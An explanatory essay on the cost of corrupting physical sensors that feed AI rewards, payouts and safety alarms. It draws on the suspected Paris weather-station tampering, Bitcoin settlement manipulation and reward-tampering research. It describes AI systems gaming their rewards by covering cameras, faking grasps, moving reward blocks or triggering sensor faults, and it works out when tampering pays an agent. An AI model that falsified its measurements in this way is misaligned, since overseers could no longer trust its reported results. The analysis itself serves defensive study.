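# The cost of corrupting the physical sensors behind AI rewards and monitoring

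## How physical readings become rewards, proofs and alarms

Machines that act in the physical world rely on sensors to detect the effects of their actions. Thermometers, cameras, flow meters and pressure pads turn physical conditions into numbers, which programs use to steer a robot, run a chemical plant or settle a bet. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines physical AI as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. That feedback passes through sensors, so anyone who can falsify a reading can change what such a system does, what it learns or the rewards it receives, without breaking into its software.

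The cost to corrupt a sensor is, roughly, the smallest combination of money, time, skill and access needed to produce a false reading. The full definition also specifies how large the error is, how long it lasts and how likely it is to be detected. An operator who knew this cost could compare it with what a tamperer stands to gain, and then decide whether to rely on the sensor for a given reward, payment or safety shutdown.

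### The measurement chain

The JCGM's entry *measuring chain*, from the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines the term as the series of elements forming a single path of the signal from a sensor to an output element. One of its examples runs from a microphone through an attenuator, a filter and an amplifier to a voltmeter. Electropedia's *measuring chain* (2001), an entry in the electrotechnical vocabulary, allows the last element to be a recording or storage device. For tampering with a machine that learns from readings, the relevant measurement chain is longer at both ends, running from the physical quantity itself through sensor, electronics, software and network to the number that a program finally uses.

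A robot picking up a blueberry shows how a physical force becomes a reward. In *DexSkin*, Wistreich, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a soft electronic skin for the two fingers of a robot gripper. The skin consists of two flexible electrode plates with a thin, squashable layer between them. The force between finger and berry pushes the plates together, which raises the capacitance (the ability to hold charge) at the point of contact. Each finger has 60 sensing spots, 12 on the domed tip and 48 around the body. A circuit board turns the capacitances into numbers. To convert these numbers to pressures, the team sealed the skin in an airtight chamber, raised the pressure steadily from 0 to 6 pounds per square inch, and fitted a curve for each spot that relates the relative change in capacitance to the pressure on it. A program then deducts points when the readings exceed a threshold.

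Let *x* be the force, *s* the sensor's response to it, *c* the effect of the electronics, software and network on the signal, and *f* the program's final calculation. The program outputs *f*(*c*(*s*(*x*))). Because it receives only *c*(*s*(*x*)) and has no independent access to *x*, a false reading has the same effect on everything downstream as a true one of the same size.

### Reward, proof and alarm

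The points in the blueberry example are a reward in the reinforcement learning sense. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the expected total of rewards, usually with later ones discounted, as in *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the reward specifies the task. For this reason, the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats the computation of reward as external to the agent in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, so that the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. When the agent controls a physical robot, this modelling convention becomes an assumption about hardware, and a robot arm that can reach its own camera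 may well violate it.

Rewards from physical readings can make robots better at handling objects. Wistreich and colleagues started with a policy that had learned to grasp by imitating human demonstrations, had no sense of touch and tended to crush the fruit. They then trained a correction to it, penalising touch readings above the threshold, large corrections, and failed grasps or transports. The robot practised on an artificial berry for 150 attempts and on real ones for the last 30. In 20 trials per policy, the share of real blueberries that arrived fully intact rose from 20% to 60%. *TaRL* (2026) describes a system that learns the reward itself from touch recordings of successful and failed demonstrations. Adding that reward raised a real robot's success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%.

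Some rewards depend less directly on a sensor. A survey also titled *Physical AI* (2026) lists rewards computed from measured state, judgments learned from examples, and pretrained models that score what a camera records. It warns that each can omit relevant conditions or introduce errors that training will exploit. A program can compute the distance to an object from measured positions, but judging cleanliness requires other evidence.

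A reading can also serve as proof that something happened. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes a design in which a general-purpose AI model directs a robot by calling separate skills, such as grasping. After each call, the system checks four things: whether the skill accepted the request, whether execution ended, whether the physical effect holds, and whether the result satisfies the user's intent. The third check exists because skills sometimes report success after failing. In the paper's example, a grasping skill reports that it has grasped a blue cup, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The camera image overrides the skill's report, so a false image at that point would leave the failure undetected.

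This kind of proof can also determine who gets paid. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, offers contracts on the daily temperature in Paris. An official measurement decides who wins. Some traders on the platform are now programs. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, in Finance Magnates, describes Polystrat, an autonomous AI agent that trades there around the clock for its human user. If such an agent holds a temperature contract, its payout depends on a thermometer it does not own and cannot inspect.

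Physical readings also serve as alarms. Grid Robotics places a fast event monitor alongside the AI model to track the user, the robot's body and the scene. If a person enters the workspace, the monitor can slow or stop the motion under fixed safety rules without waiting for the model's output. Industrial control has used similar arrangements for much longer, and AI systems now operate inside them. At Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the automation company Yokogawa put several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents in charge of removing acid gas from the raw product. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. The training reward therefore came from a simulation, but the running plant's protection still depends on real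 instruments. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gas, along with less manual intervention, which presumably means that more of the supervision depends on the readings. Falsified readings can do harm by hiding a real danger or by setting off a false alarm that halts the work.

### Where a reading can go wrong on purpose

Tampering means deliberately making a recorded reading differ from what it is meant to show. The formula above has four places to do it.

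The tamperer can change *x*, the thing measured, without altering any instrument. This is source manipulation, in which an unaltered sensor correctly measures a condition that someone has arranged. The tamperer can also cover, recalibrate or replace *s*, the sensor, or alter the data in transit between the sensor and the program. Finally, the tamperer can rewrite *f*, the program that computes the reward or payment. *REALab* (2020) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system at a trading firm that finds subtle modifications to the function computing net profit.

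In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) distinguish "measurement tampering", where an AI system interferes with sensors or data collection, from "reward tampering", which directly changes the reward function or the process that calculates it. They expect measurement tampering especially in systems with bodies and reward tampering especially in systems without them, such as coding assistants.

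The main concern here is tampering with the sensor or the thing it measures. Computer security has familiar tools for protecting data in transit and reward code, such as encryption, signatures and access controls. These tools don't help if a temperature reading, for example, was already false when the electronics first recorded it.

### Tampering, error and poor measures

Readings can also mislead without tampering, because sensors wear, drift and differ from one unit to the next. To measure the effect, Wistreich and colleagues trained a robot to turn a pen upright in its grip, and to do it again after a person knocked the pen back. The robot completed both stages in 20 of 20 trials with its original pair of sensor skins, 5 of 20 with replacements from another production batch, and 14 of 20 with the replacements after calibration. Calibration helps this much because the error stays the same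 while someone corrects it, whereas a tamperer who learns of the correction can adjust to it.

A badly chosen measure can reward the wrong behaviour even when the sensor works as intended. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, an AI model that scores camera images of an attempt against the instruction. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the team instead based the reward on the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error. The pattern carried over to a physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer's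 scores, compared with 10.0% after training on the completion record.

The images in this experiment were accurate, but the scoring failed. Most of the untrained robot's failures made little progress and scored low, whereas opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored far higher. Training makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced low-scoring failures. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Robometer scored 0.850 at separating successes from failures in general, but only 0.539 at separating successes from wrong-drawer failures.

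Making the camera's readings harder to falsify would not have helped with the drawer task. The cost to corrupt a sensor measures how well it resists tampering, and a tamper-resistant sensor can still feed a poorly designed reward.

The categories overlap, though. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a well-known thought experiment about a cleaning robot that earns its reward by seeing no mess. The robot might close its cameras, or it might create messes in order to clean them up. Closing the cameras is sensor tampering, but when the robot creates messes, the cameras stay accurate and the measure is at fault. The paper connects both to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

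Accidental sensor error can also become tampering when a learning system learns to trigger it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a simulated robot with a fault modelled on real failures of motion sensors in legged machines. When the robot moves fast enough and its contact forces pass a threshold, the fault adds ten times the contact force to the reward. This is a malfunction if the robot triggers it by accident, but a policy trained to land hard because hard landings earn more reward produces false readings systematically, and recalibrating once will not necessarily stop it.

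### Outsiders and the system itself

The familiar kind of tamperer is an outside person or organisation that profits when a machine or a market accepts a false reading. The Paris temperature contracts are a suspected case. Insurance Journal reported in April 2026 that Météo-France, the national forecasting service, had examined its sensor data, inspected the weather station and filed a complaint with the airport police, after betting on the contracts reached more than double the typical volume. The investigation was still open at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026).

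The other kind is the AI system whose performance the sensor is supposed to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard example of reward hacking, in which a robot learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes a broader worry, that an AI system could manipulate several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. Adding another sensor, the obvious precaution, would not prevent this.

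An early case of the problem occurred in simulation in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such episodes, describes an experiment in which a person watched a simulated robot hand through a single virtual camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. On a physical robot, this would be source manipulation, because the camera would be working and the robot would have changed the scene in front of it.

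The system need not have planned to deceive anyone. To count as corrupting the reading, it seems enough that training reinforced the behaviour because of its effect on the reading, since the operator sees the same false picture either way. But the system faced different obstacles from an outsider, who has to find money, equipment and a way to the sensor, and may face prosecution. The simulated hand was already in view of the camera, and the system mainly needed enough practice to learn that the trick earned reward.

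## What the cost to corrupt a sensor means

The cost to corrupt a sensor is the least anyone must spend, by any route, to produce a false reading of a stated size and duration at a stated risk of detection. In symbols:

The cost to corrupt a sensor, *C*(*e*, *t*, *p*), is the minimum of cost(*r*) over every route *r* that shifts the reading by at least *e*, keeps it shifted for at least *t*, and has at most a *p* chance of being detected.

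A route is any way of acting on the measurement chain or on the thing measured, so it can involve a technician as well as a cable. Its cost includes money, equipment, time, skill and access, all converted to one unit. A tamperer who wants a larger error, a longer-lasting one or a smaller risk has fewer routes to choose from, so each of these requirements can raise the cost of corrupting the sensor or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

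"Anyone" includes insiders. If a maintenance worker already has the key to the instrument's enclosure, the cost to corrupt the sensor is what that worker would have to spend, even if a burglar would have to spend more. An operator who trusts the staff can leave insiders out of the calculation, but should then label the result as the cost for outsiders only.

### The Paris weather station

Much of this can remain unknown in a real case, such as the suspected tampering linked to the Paris temperature bets. Insurance Journal reports that Météo-France's station at Charles de Gaulle airport recorded sudden evening jumps of about 4°C on 6 April 2026 and 5°C on 15 April, and that each jump set the day's high. On the second evening, the reading had fallen from 18.8°C to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. Traders had put roughly $1.4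 million into the contracts for the two days.

According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one anonymous trader bet $119 on a high above 18°C on 15 April and made a $21,398 profit, about 180 times the stake. The bet was 20 times larger than the trader's typical wager, and the account disappeared after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that no other station in the area recorded the spike.

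None of this shows that the winning trader touched the thermometer. Météo-France told DL News that it filed its complaint because of "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of sensor data. This seems to indicate interference at the station itself, but the office declined to answer further questions. Forum users guessed that someone had used a hair dryer or a lighter, and Euronews (2026) described the hair-dryer story as an unverified rumour. The April reports give figures for the gain but not for what the tamperer spent, and they don't establish the method.

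The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to the national office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. In July, the regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. Polymarket challenged the block in court in August, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026). The tampering investigation was still open at the end of August, and it is unclear whether it has since concluded.

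Polymarket had already switched thermometers, and from 19 April it settled the Paris contracts on readings from Le Bourget, another airport near the city. A tamperer still has to falsify only one instrument, so the switch raised the cost to corrupt only if the new station is harder to reach or better watched than the old one.

### Why the size of the error matters

A temperature contract pays when the reading crosses a threshold, so a tamperer needs an error as large as the gap between the untampered reading and that threshold. That gap, and so the cost of tampering, changes from day to day. Euronews reports that on 6 April a trader bet on readings above 21°C when the consensus was 18°C, and made almost €30,000. A 3°C error is presumably harder to produce than a 0.5°C one, but it can pay better, because few people expect the untampered reading to reach the threshold and the bet is therefore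 cheap to buy.

A much larger body of evidence comes from bets on the price of Bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. An oracle, a service that reports facts about the world to an automated contract or market, supplies the price by averaging prices from several large exchanges. A trader who holds the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price above or below the starting price. This is the financial counterpart of source manipulation, because the oracle correctly reports a price that someone has moved.

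After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. In the roughly 6% of windows that traders priced as nearly even, where a small push could decide the result, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the others. Even a side with a 90–100% chance just before the close, which normally lost 1% of the time, lost 34% of the time when an unusually heavy burst of orders ran against it.

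### Why duration matters

The Paris contracts paid on the day's highest temperature, so a false reading that lasted a few minutes was enough to change the payout. If they had paid on the 24-hour average, a 5°C error lasting 12 minutes would have moved the result by about 0.04°C. Changing the payout would then probably have cost far more, even with the same thermometer, fence and airport police.

Polymarket later made a change of this kind to its Bitcoin contract. From 14 August 2026 it settled on the average price over the final 60 seconds, so a push confined to the last ten seconds moved the settlement price a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets as manipulators in the 79 days before the switch. Together these wallets made $7.4 million in profit in the windows that showed signs of manipulation, and $8,000 over the next 79 days.

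Luck alone can explain some of that fall, because the study picked the wallets by their past profits, and a group chosen for having won will tend to win less afterwards. The trading data are better evidence. The late surge of Bitcoin orders largely disappeared after the switch, and the pushes that remained no longer made the underdog win more often than usual. Traders also didn't seem to adapt by spreading their orders over the full minute.

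With alarms, how long the false reading must last depends on the direction of the error. A tamperer who wants to halt a plant may need a high reading for only a moment, but one who wants to hide a leak has to keep the reading low for as long as the leak lasts. The same gas detector can therefore cost little to corrupt upwards and much more to corrupt downwards, so a single cost figure for it would be misleading.

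### Why the risk of detection matters

If someone did tamper with the Paris station, they accepted a very high risk of detection. Hobbyists on a weather forum flagged the data, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies insurance policies that pay out on weather readings at the airport. To produce the same false high without raising suspicion, the person would have needed a slower rise, a plausible humidity record and matching temperatures at nearby stations. For the same thermometer, *C* may differ enormously depending on whether the detection risk is near one or near zero.

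The definition also needs a deadline for detection. If someone notices a false reading before a payment or a shutdown, the operator can discard it and the tamperer gains nothing. If someone notices it afterwards, the tamperer may be prosecuted, but the false reading has already had its effect. In Paris, the trader had already profited by the time the suspected tampering became a police matter.

### One use or many

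Tampering usually has a fixed cost *F*, such as the cost of learning how the system works or getting a copy of a key, and a cost *v* that recurs with each false reading. Producing *n* false readings therefore costs *F* + *nv* in total, or *F*/*n* + *v* each. A method that costs $10,000 to develop and $10 to repeat costs $10,010 for one false reading, but $20 per reading for a thousand. If each false reading earns $500, an attacker would lose money on one but profit from a thousand.

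The average falls more slowly if the operator repairs the sensor or installs a new lock and the tamperer has to pay *F* again. The two jumps at Charles de Gaulle were nine days apart, and Polymarket used the same station for both.

### What the cost is often confused with

Unlike the probability of tampering, the cost to corrupt a sensor doesn't depend on who stands to gain. A thermometer in a public park may be very cheap to corrupt, but nobody tampers with it until money depends on its readings. The Paris station's value to a tamperer came from a betting market, and a new contract can raise that value overnight without any change to the instrument.

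A sensor's purchase price is a poor guide to the cost of corrupting it. An expensive instrument gives a false reading as readily as a cheap one if someone changes the air, light or pressure around it, which may cost very little. A cheap sensor can be expensive to corrupt if it sits in a guarded room.

A very reliable sensor can still be very easy to corrupt, because engineers estimate failure rates from accidental faults. If two sensors each fail one day in a thousand and their faults are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. Someone tampering with them can choose the day and the direction of the error, and may be able to corrupt both sensors at once.

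### When tampering does not pay

To set the cost against the gain, let *G* be the gain from corruption, meaning what the tamperer gets if the false reading is accepted. Let *q* be the chance that someone identifies and punishes the tamperer, and *L* the punishment expressed in money. On average, tampering does not pay if

*G* < *C* + *qL*.

The penalty term goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated offending as a choice under risk. The offender's expected utility is *q* · *U*(*Y* − *L*) + (1 − *q*) · *U*(*Y*), where *Y* is the income from the offence and *U* translates money into satisfaction. For somebody who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to *Y* − *qL*. Replacing *Y* with *G* − *C* and requiring the result to be negative gives the inequality above. Other people respond differently to the same average, and Becker showed that offenders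 who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its severity.

The chance *q* of punishment is usually smaller than the chance *p* that someone notices the false reading, since people may notice it without learning who caused it. ANJ says the Paris case revealed that Polymarket had no system to verify the identity of its French and European users. If a person who stood to make $21,398 spent almost nothing and expected a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the punishment would have to be as bad for that person as losing more than about $214,000 for the inequality to hold.

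*C* and *q* also both depend on the tampering method. A careless method may be cheap but risky, and a careful one expensive but safe. The tamperer will choose the method with the lowest sum of cost and expected penalty. An operator therefore has to check the inequality across the whole range of methods, because a sensor can satisfy it comfortably for a careless attack and fail it for a careful one, or the reverse.

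US law already includes a similar standard, though without a number. Dai and colleagues point out that it requires every contract on a regulated exchange to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The law did not cover the Paris bets because the trader placed them on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange.

### How oracles make the cost explicit

Designers of oracles for automated markets use a simplified version of the inequality, in which the cost of corrupting the oracle must exceed the profit from doing so. They often create that cost by requiring participants to deposit a stake, which is money they forfeit if they misreport.

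*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a system in which people decide the outcome. The prediction market Polymarket uses UMA, an oracle that accepts a proposed result unless somebody challenges it. Challenged results go to a vote of people who have staked UMA's tokens. In March 2025, this process settled a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. The market paid out on "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed.

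UMA relies partly on the expectation that a corrupt vote would reduce the value of its token and so hurt the voters. Liu and colleagues object that this loss isn't tied to what someone can earn by corrupting a particular market, and that it doesn't compensate the traders who lose out. They propose that voters commit a stake to each disputed market, and that a second body be able to review the result afterwards and confiscate the stake behind a wrong vote.

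The protocol allows a vote only if the total stake is at least π/α, where π is the most that anyone could gain from a wrong settlement and α is the share of the vote needed to force one. If the possible gain is $100,000 and the threshold is one half, voters must stake at least $200,000 in total, so whoever controls enough votes to force the wrong result risks at least $100,000.

A further condition applies when a voter commits the same stake to more than one market. Suppose a voter commits the same $100,000 to two markets and could gain $100,000 by corrupting either. The stake covers each gain separately, but corrupting both would earn $200,000 and forfeit only $100,000. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each market's required stake among its voters in proportion to their commitments. They then add up each voter's shares across all markets and admit the markets only if no voter's total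 exceeds what that voter can lose.

They prove that when both conditions hold, no group of voters can profit by forcing wrong results, even if it coordinates across several markets. The proof assigns the gain from each corrupted market to the voters who supported the wrong outcome, in proportion to the stake they used. The two conditions guarantee that no voter's assigned gain exceeds that voter's loss, so the group's total gain cannot exceed its total loss.

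The protection looks affordable. In simulations with historical Polymarket and UMA data, Liu and colleagues found that a reward of about $120 or less would persuade enough voters to take part in 99% of admitted markets under their baseline assumptions, and less than $500 would be enough when checking the evidence was expensive.

The theorem holds only if each market has a definite correct outcome that voters can check from public evidence, and voters act in their own financial interest. The estimate of the possible gain must also be a true upper limit, somebody must appeal every manipulated result in time, and the reviewing body must confiscate the right stakes. An appeal doesn't reverse the payout, but the confiscated stakes can compensate traders who lost money because of the wrong result.

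The assumption about public evidence is the weak point for a market that settles on a sensor reading. If a contract pays on the temperature recorded at a named station, an honest voter looks up the record and votes accordingly. Even with a perfectly secure vote, the market could therefore have paid out on the Paris spike. The Bitcoin contract had the same weakness, since the traders who pushed the price did not need to corrupt the oracle.

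The two costs also become known in different ways. A stake of $200,000 is recorded in a ledger, so the designer knows how much a wrong vote puts at risk. A thermometer has no deposit, so its operator has to estimate the cost by thinking of ways to corrupt it and pricing them.

### Where the argument can fail

Estimates of the cost to corrupt a sensor tend to be too high, which makes the sensor look safer than it is. The cheapest known method gives only an upper bound on the true cost, but an operator who wants to deter attackers needs a lower bound. If testers find a method that costs $5,000, there may still be a $50 method that nobody tried. Finding a cheap attack can show that a sensor is unsafe for a given purpose, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it is safe. That evidence is stronger when testers have looked for a wider range of methods.

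The cheapest attack may target a person rather than equipment. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes. An operator who had estimated only the cost of hacking the newspaper's website would have missed this risk.

The gain from corrupting a sensor is also hard to measure, even afterwards. NPR gives $21,398 for one trader on 15 April, while dev.ua's *Criminals likely made tens of thousands of dollars at Polymarket* cites The Guardian for a figure of more than $280,000 for three anonymous wallets on the same day. The $1.4 million in total bets is a cautious upper limit for the two contracts, but it leaves out everything else that depends on the thermometer. The airport uses the station's readings to choose runways and space aircraft, and Hallali's insurance clients have policies that depend on them.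 Météo-France could add up the uses it knows about, but anyone can write a new contract on a published temperature without telling it, so a cost to corrupt that was high enough when the operator calculated it can become too low without any change to the sensor.

Capping the bets on any one reading would help, as long as the tamperer can't repeat the attack. Dai and colleagues estimate that 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the two months before their main sample ended, in about 1,600 windows that showed signs of manipulation. That is roughly $5,000 per window for all the wallets combined, which might not have covered the cost of working out the method and using it once. Someone who can repeat the attack has to weigh the gain per reading against the running cost plus the expected penalty per reading. The fixed cost deters only people who can't expect to spread it over many attempts.

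The inequality also assumes that the tamperer wants money. Someone who wants to disrupt an airport, discredit a weather service or win an argument on a forum may be willing to lose money on the attempt, and the size of the betting market does not affect how much they will spend. *G* could include the amount a tamperer would pay for such a result, but an operator has little basis for estimating it. For a safety alarm, it is probably more useful to compare the cost to corrupt with the resources of the people who might want to cause harm.

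The inequality fits an AI system trained on a sensor's reading even less well, because the system gains reward, and its costs are mostly practice attempts and the reward it gives up while making them.

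## When the AI system itself gains from a false reading

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mathematically models an agent that learns from rewards that may be false. In one imaginary example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then reports the maximum reward, so ordinary training would teach the robot to stay in the shower.

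### True and observed reward

The model changes the usual reinforcement learning setup by giving each state of the world two rewards instead of one. The true reward *R*(*s*) measures how well state *s* serves the task the designers intended, and the observed reward *R̂*(*s*) is the number the agent receives. A corruption function *κ* connects them:

*R̂*(*s*) = *κ*(*s*, *R*(*s*)).

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the shower, the function *κ* turns any true reward into 1, and in an ordinary room it leaves the reward unchanged. Because *κ* covers the whole measurement chain, it represents a short-circuited sensor, a bug in the reward program and a deliberate falsification in the same way.

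Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no strategy can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible strategy, because the readings then carry no information about the true reward. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes could be the false one.

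Even under favourable assumptions, an agent can lose most of the true reward available. Suppose that the designers guarantee some states to be free of corruption, that at most *k* of the others are corrupt, that truly good states are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. In some environments with *N* states, an agent that maximises observed reward still has a long-run regret of 1 − 1/*N* per step, which is nearly the maximum when *N* is large. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly. It has no way to learn which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever reading seems to indicate the highest true reward, and that reading may be corrupt.

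### Two partial remedies

One remedy is a quantilising agent, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor. The agent tries every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least *δ*, picks one of them at random instead of looking for the single best state, and stays there.

This helps because it limits the chance of picking a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues assume that, for any *δ*, at least a fraction 1 − *δ* of the states have a true reward above *δ*. If at most *k* of the *N* states are corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most *k*/((1 − *δ*)*N*), and any other pick earns at least *δ*. Setting *δ* = 1 − √(*k*/*N*) makes that chance at most √(*k*/*N*), so the expected true reward per step is at least (1 − √(*k*/*N*))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the expected loss is at most about 6% of the maximum reward.

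In a simulated grid of 25 tiles, a standard learning algorithm settled on the one corrupt tile. Its average observed reward was 0.92, but its true reward was only 0.01. A quantilising agent with *δ* = 0.8 had about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs, presumably because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile.

The guarantee weakens as false readings become possible in more states. If a robot can cover its camera from anywhere in the room, it can make almost every state look good, so choosing at random among the states that look good gives little protection.

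Everitt and colleagues also consider decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state's reward from other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for showering only while it stands in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading. With decoupled feedback, it could ask a person in the kitchen what showering is worth. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most *k* states are corrupt, an agent using such reports can bring its long-run regret per step down to zero, provided it can check each state's reward from at least one state known to be safe or from more than 2*k* states. With more than 2*k* reports and at most *k* false ones, the majority must be true, so three reports on each state are enough if one state may be corrupt.

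The majority vote works only if most vantage points give accurate reports. If a robot sticks a picture over its camera lens, the picture stays there wherever the robot goes, so most of its later reports may be false. A person's evaluation would still help, as long as the person doesn't rely on the same camera.

### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

The example of the picture on the lens comes from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019). The paper distinguishes reward function tampering, which includes changing the feedback that trains the reward program, from input tampering, which means falsifying what that program receives. Gipiškis and colleagues later drew a similar distinction between reward tampering and measurement tampering. In another of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving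 car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

Falsifying a physical sensor is input tampering, and defences against function tampering may not reduce an agent's incentive to do it. In one such defence, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting the function for later use. But if the task is to collect diamonds, the current function would still give full reward for a picture of a diamond on the camera lens.

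To address input tampering, the paper considers basing rewards on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. A robot that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can work out from its earlier observations that no diamond is there, so a reward calculated from that estimate would not rise. This works only if the reward program interprets the estimate correctly and the observations sometimes reveal the truth. The argument is theoretical, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave experiments to later work.

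Tampering can deprive the agent of information. If the robot and the reward program share a camera, a robot that covers the lens can no longer see where it is going, which may reduce its later rewards. Giving the reward program its own camera removes this drawback, which strengthens the incentive to tamper. The separate camera may still be the better design if the robot cannot reach it.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

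*REALab*, a simulation platform from DeepMind, represents the reward as the distance between two blocks that an agent can move in a 3D world. A program sets each new reward by moving one of the blocks, and the agent learns from whatever distance is between them. If the agent moves the block that the program uses, the error lasts until the program sets the next reward. Moving the other block, which serves as the reference point, makes all later readings wrong.

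The intended task was to collect apples. An agent trained on rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent trained to imitate demonstrated actions collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on the long-run value of each possible action and always took the one rated highest. It mostly collected apples, but it picked up the blocks whenever it came close enough to change the reading immediately.

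The advice-following agent considered only the immediate effect of each action, so distance protected the blocks from it. The reward-trained agent also took later rewards into account, so having to cross the room did not stop it. Both results come from a simulation, which can test how a learning algorithm responds to an opportunity to tamper but not how hard a real sensor is to reach.

### What tampering costs a learner

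How much reward an AI system gives up by tampering depends partly on how far away the sensor is. Suppose honest work earns *h* per step. Reaching the sensor takes *m* steps without reward, after which the false reading pays *g* per step. With a discount factor γ, honest work is worth *h*/(1 − γ) and tampering is worth γᵐ*g*/(1 − γ), so tampering pays if

γᵐ*g* > *h*.

Whether distance protects a sensor from tampering depends partly on the agent's discount factor, γ. If honest work yields half as much reward as the false reading, an agent with γ = 0.99 gains by tampering with a sensor up to 68 steps away. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the limit is 6 steps.

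The risk of correction also makes tampering less worthwhile. Suppose that at each step after the tampering, someone has a chance *d* of noticing and ending the run, after which the agent gets no more reward. Once the agent has reached the sensor, the false reading is worth *g*/(1 − γ(1 − *d*)). With γ = 0.99 and the same rewards as before, a 2% chance of detection per step makes tampering a loss even if the sensor is right next to the agent.

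The agent also has to discover the method, since training can reinforce only behaviour that occurs. *REALab* lists several conditions that make discovery easier. If an agent chooses among high-level instructions that another controller carries out, complicated tampering may take only one choice. Accidental tampering is also more likely when the task requires the agent to handle the things that produce its feedback. Such contact is hard to avoid with physical sensors. Designers can put the reward program on a computer in another room, but a touch sensor has to be where the robot touches things.

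A penalty changes what the system learns only if it enters the learning signal. If an operator spots a false reading, fines the contractor and deletes the attempt from the training data, training neither reinforces nor discourages the behaviour. Keeping the attempt in the data with a low reward would discourage the behaviour.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a system that aims for high reward on the current episode, or attempt. The prospect of a penalty in a later episode would not deter it, although training on that penalty could still change it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving AI systems the reward they seek if doing so takes few resources, and withholding it if developers notice dangerous behaviour. A system would then risk losing that reward by tampering.

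The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how large a penalty has to be. Before training, wrong-drawer failures made up 14.1% of attempts and scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. When training pushes only weakly towards higher scores, a penalty stops these failures from becoming more common if it brings their average score down to the average for all attempts. Subtracting a penalty *z* from every wrong-drawer score also lowers the overall average by 0.141*z*, so the condition is 0.61 − *z* ≤ 0.32 − 0.141*z*, and *z* must be at least about 0.34. If inspectors caught only half of these failures, the penalty for each one they caught would have to be about 0.68. This calculation is a version of the deterrence inequality with reward in place of money. The robot did not falsify its camera images, but the same calculation would apply to one that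 did.

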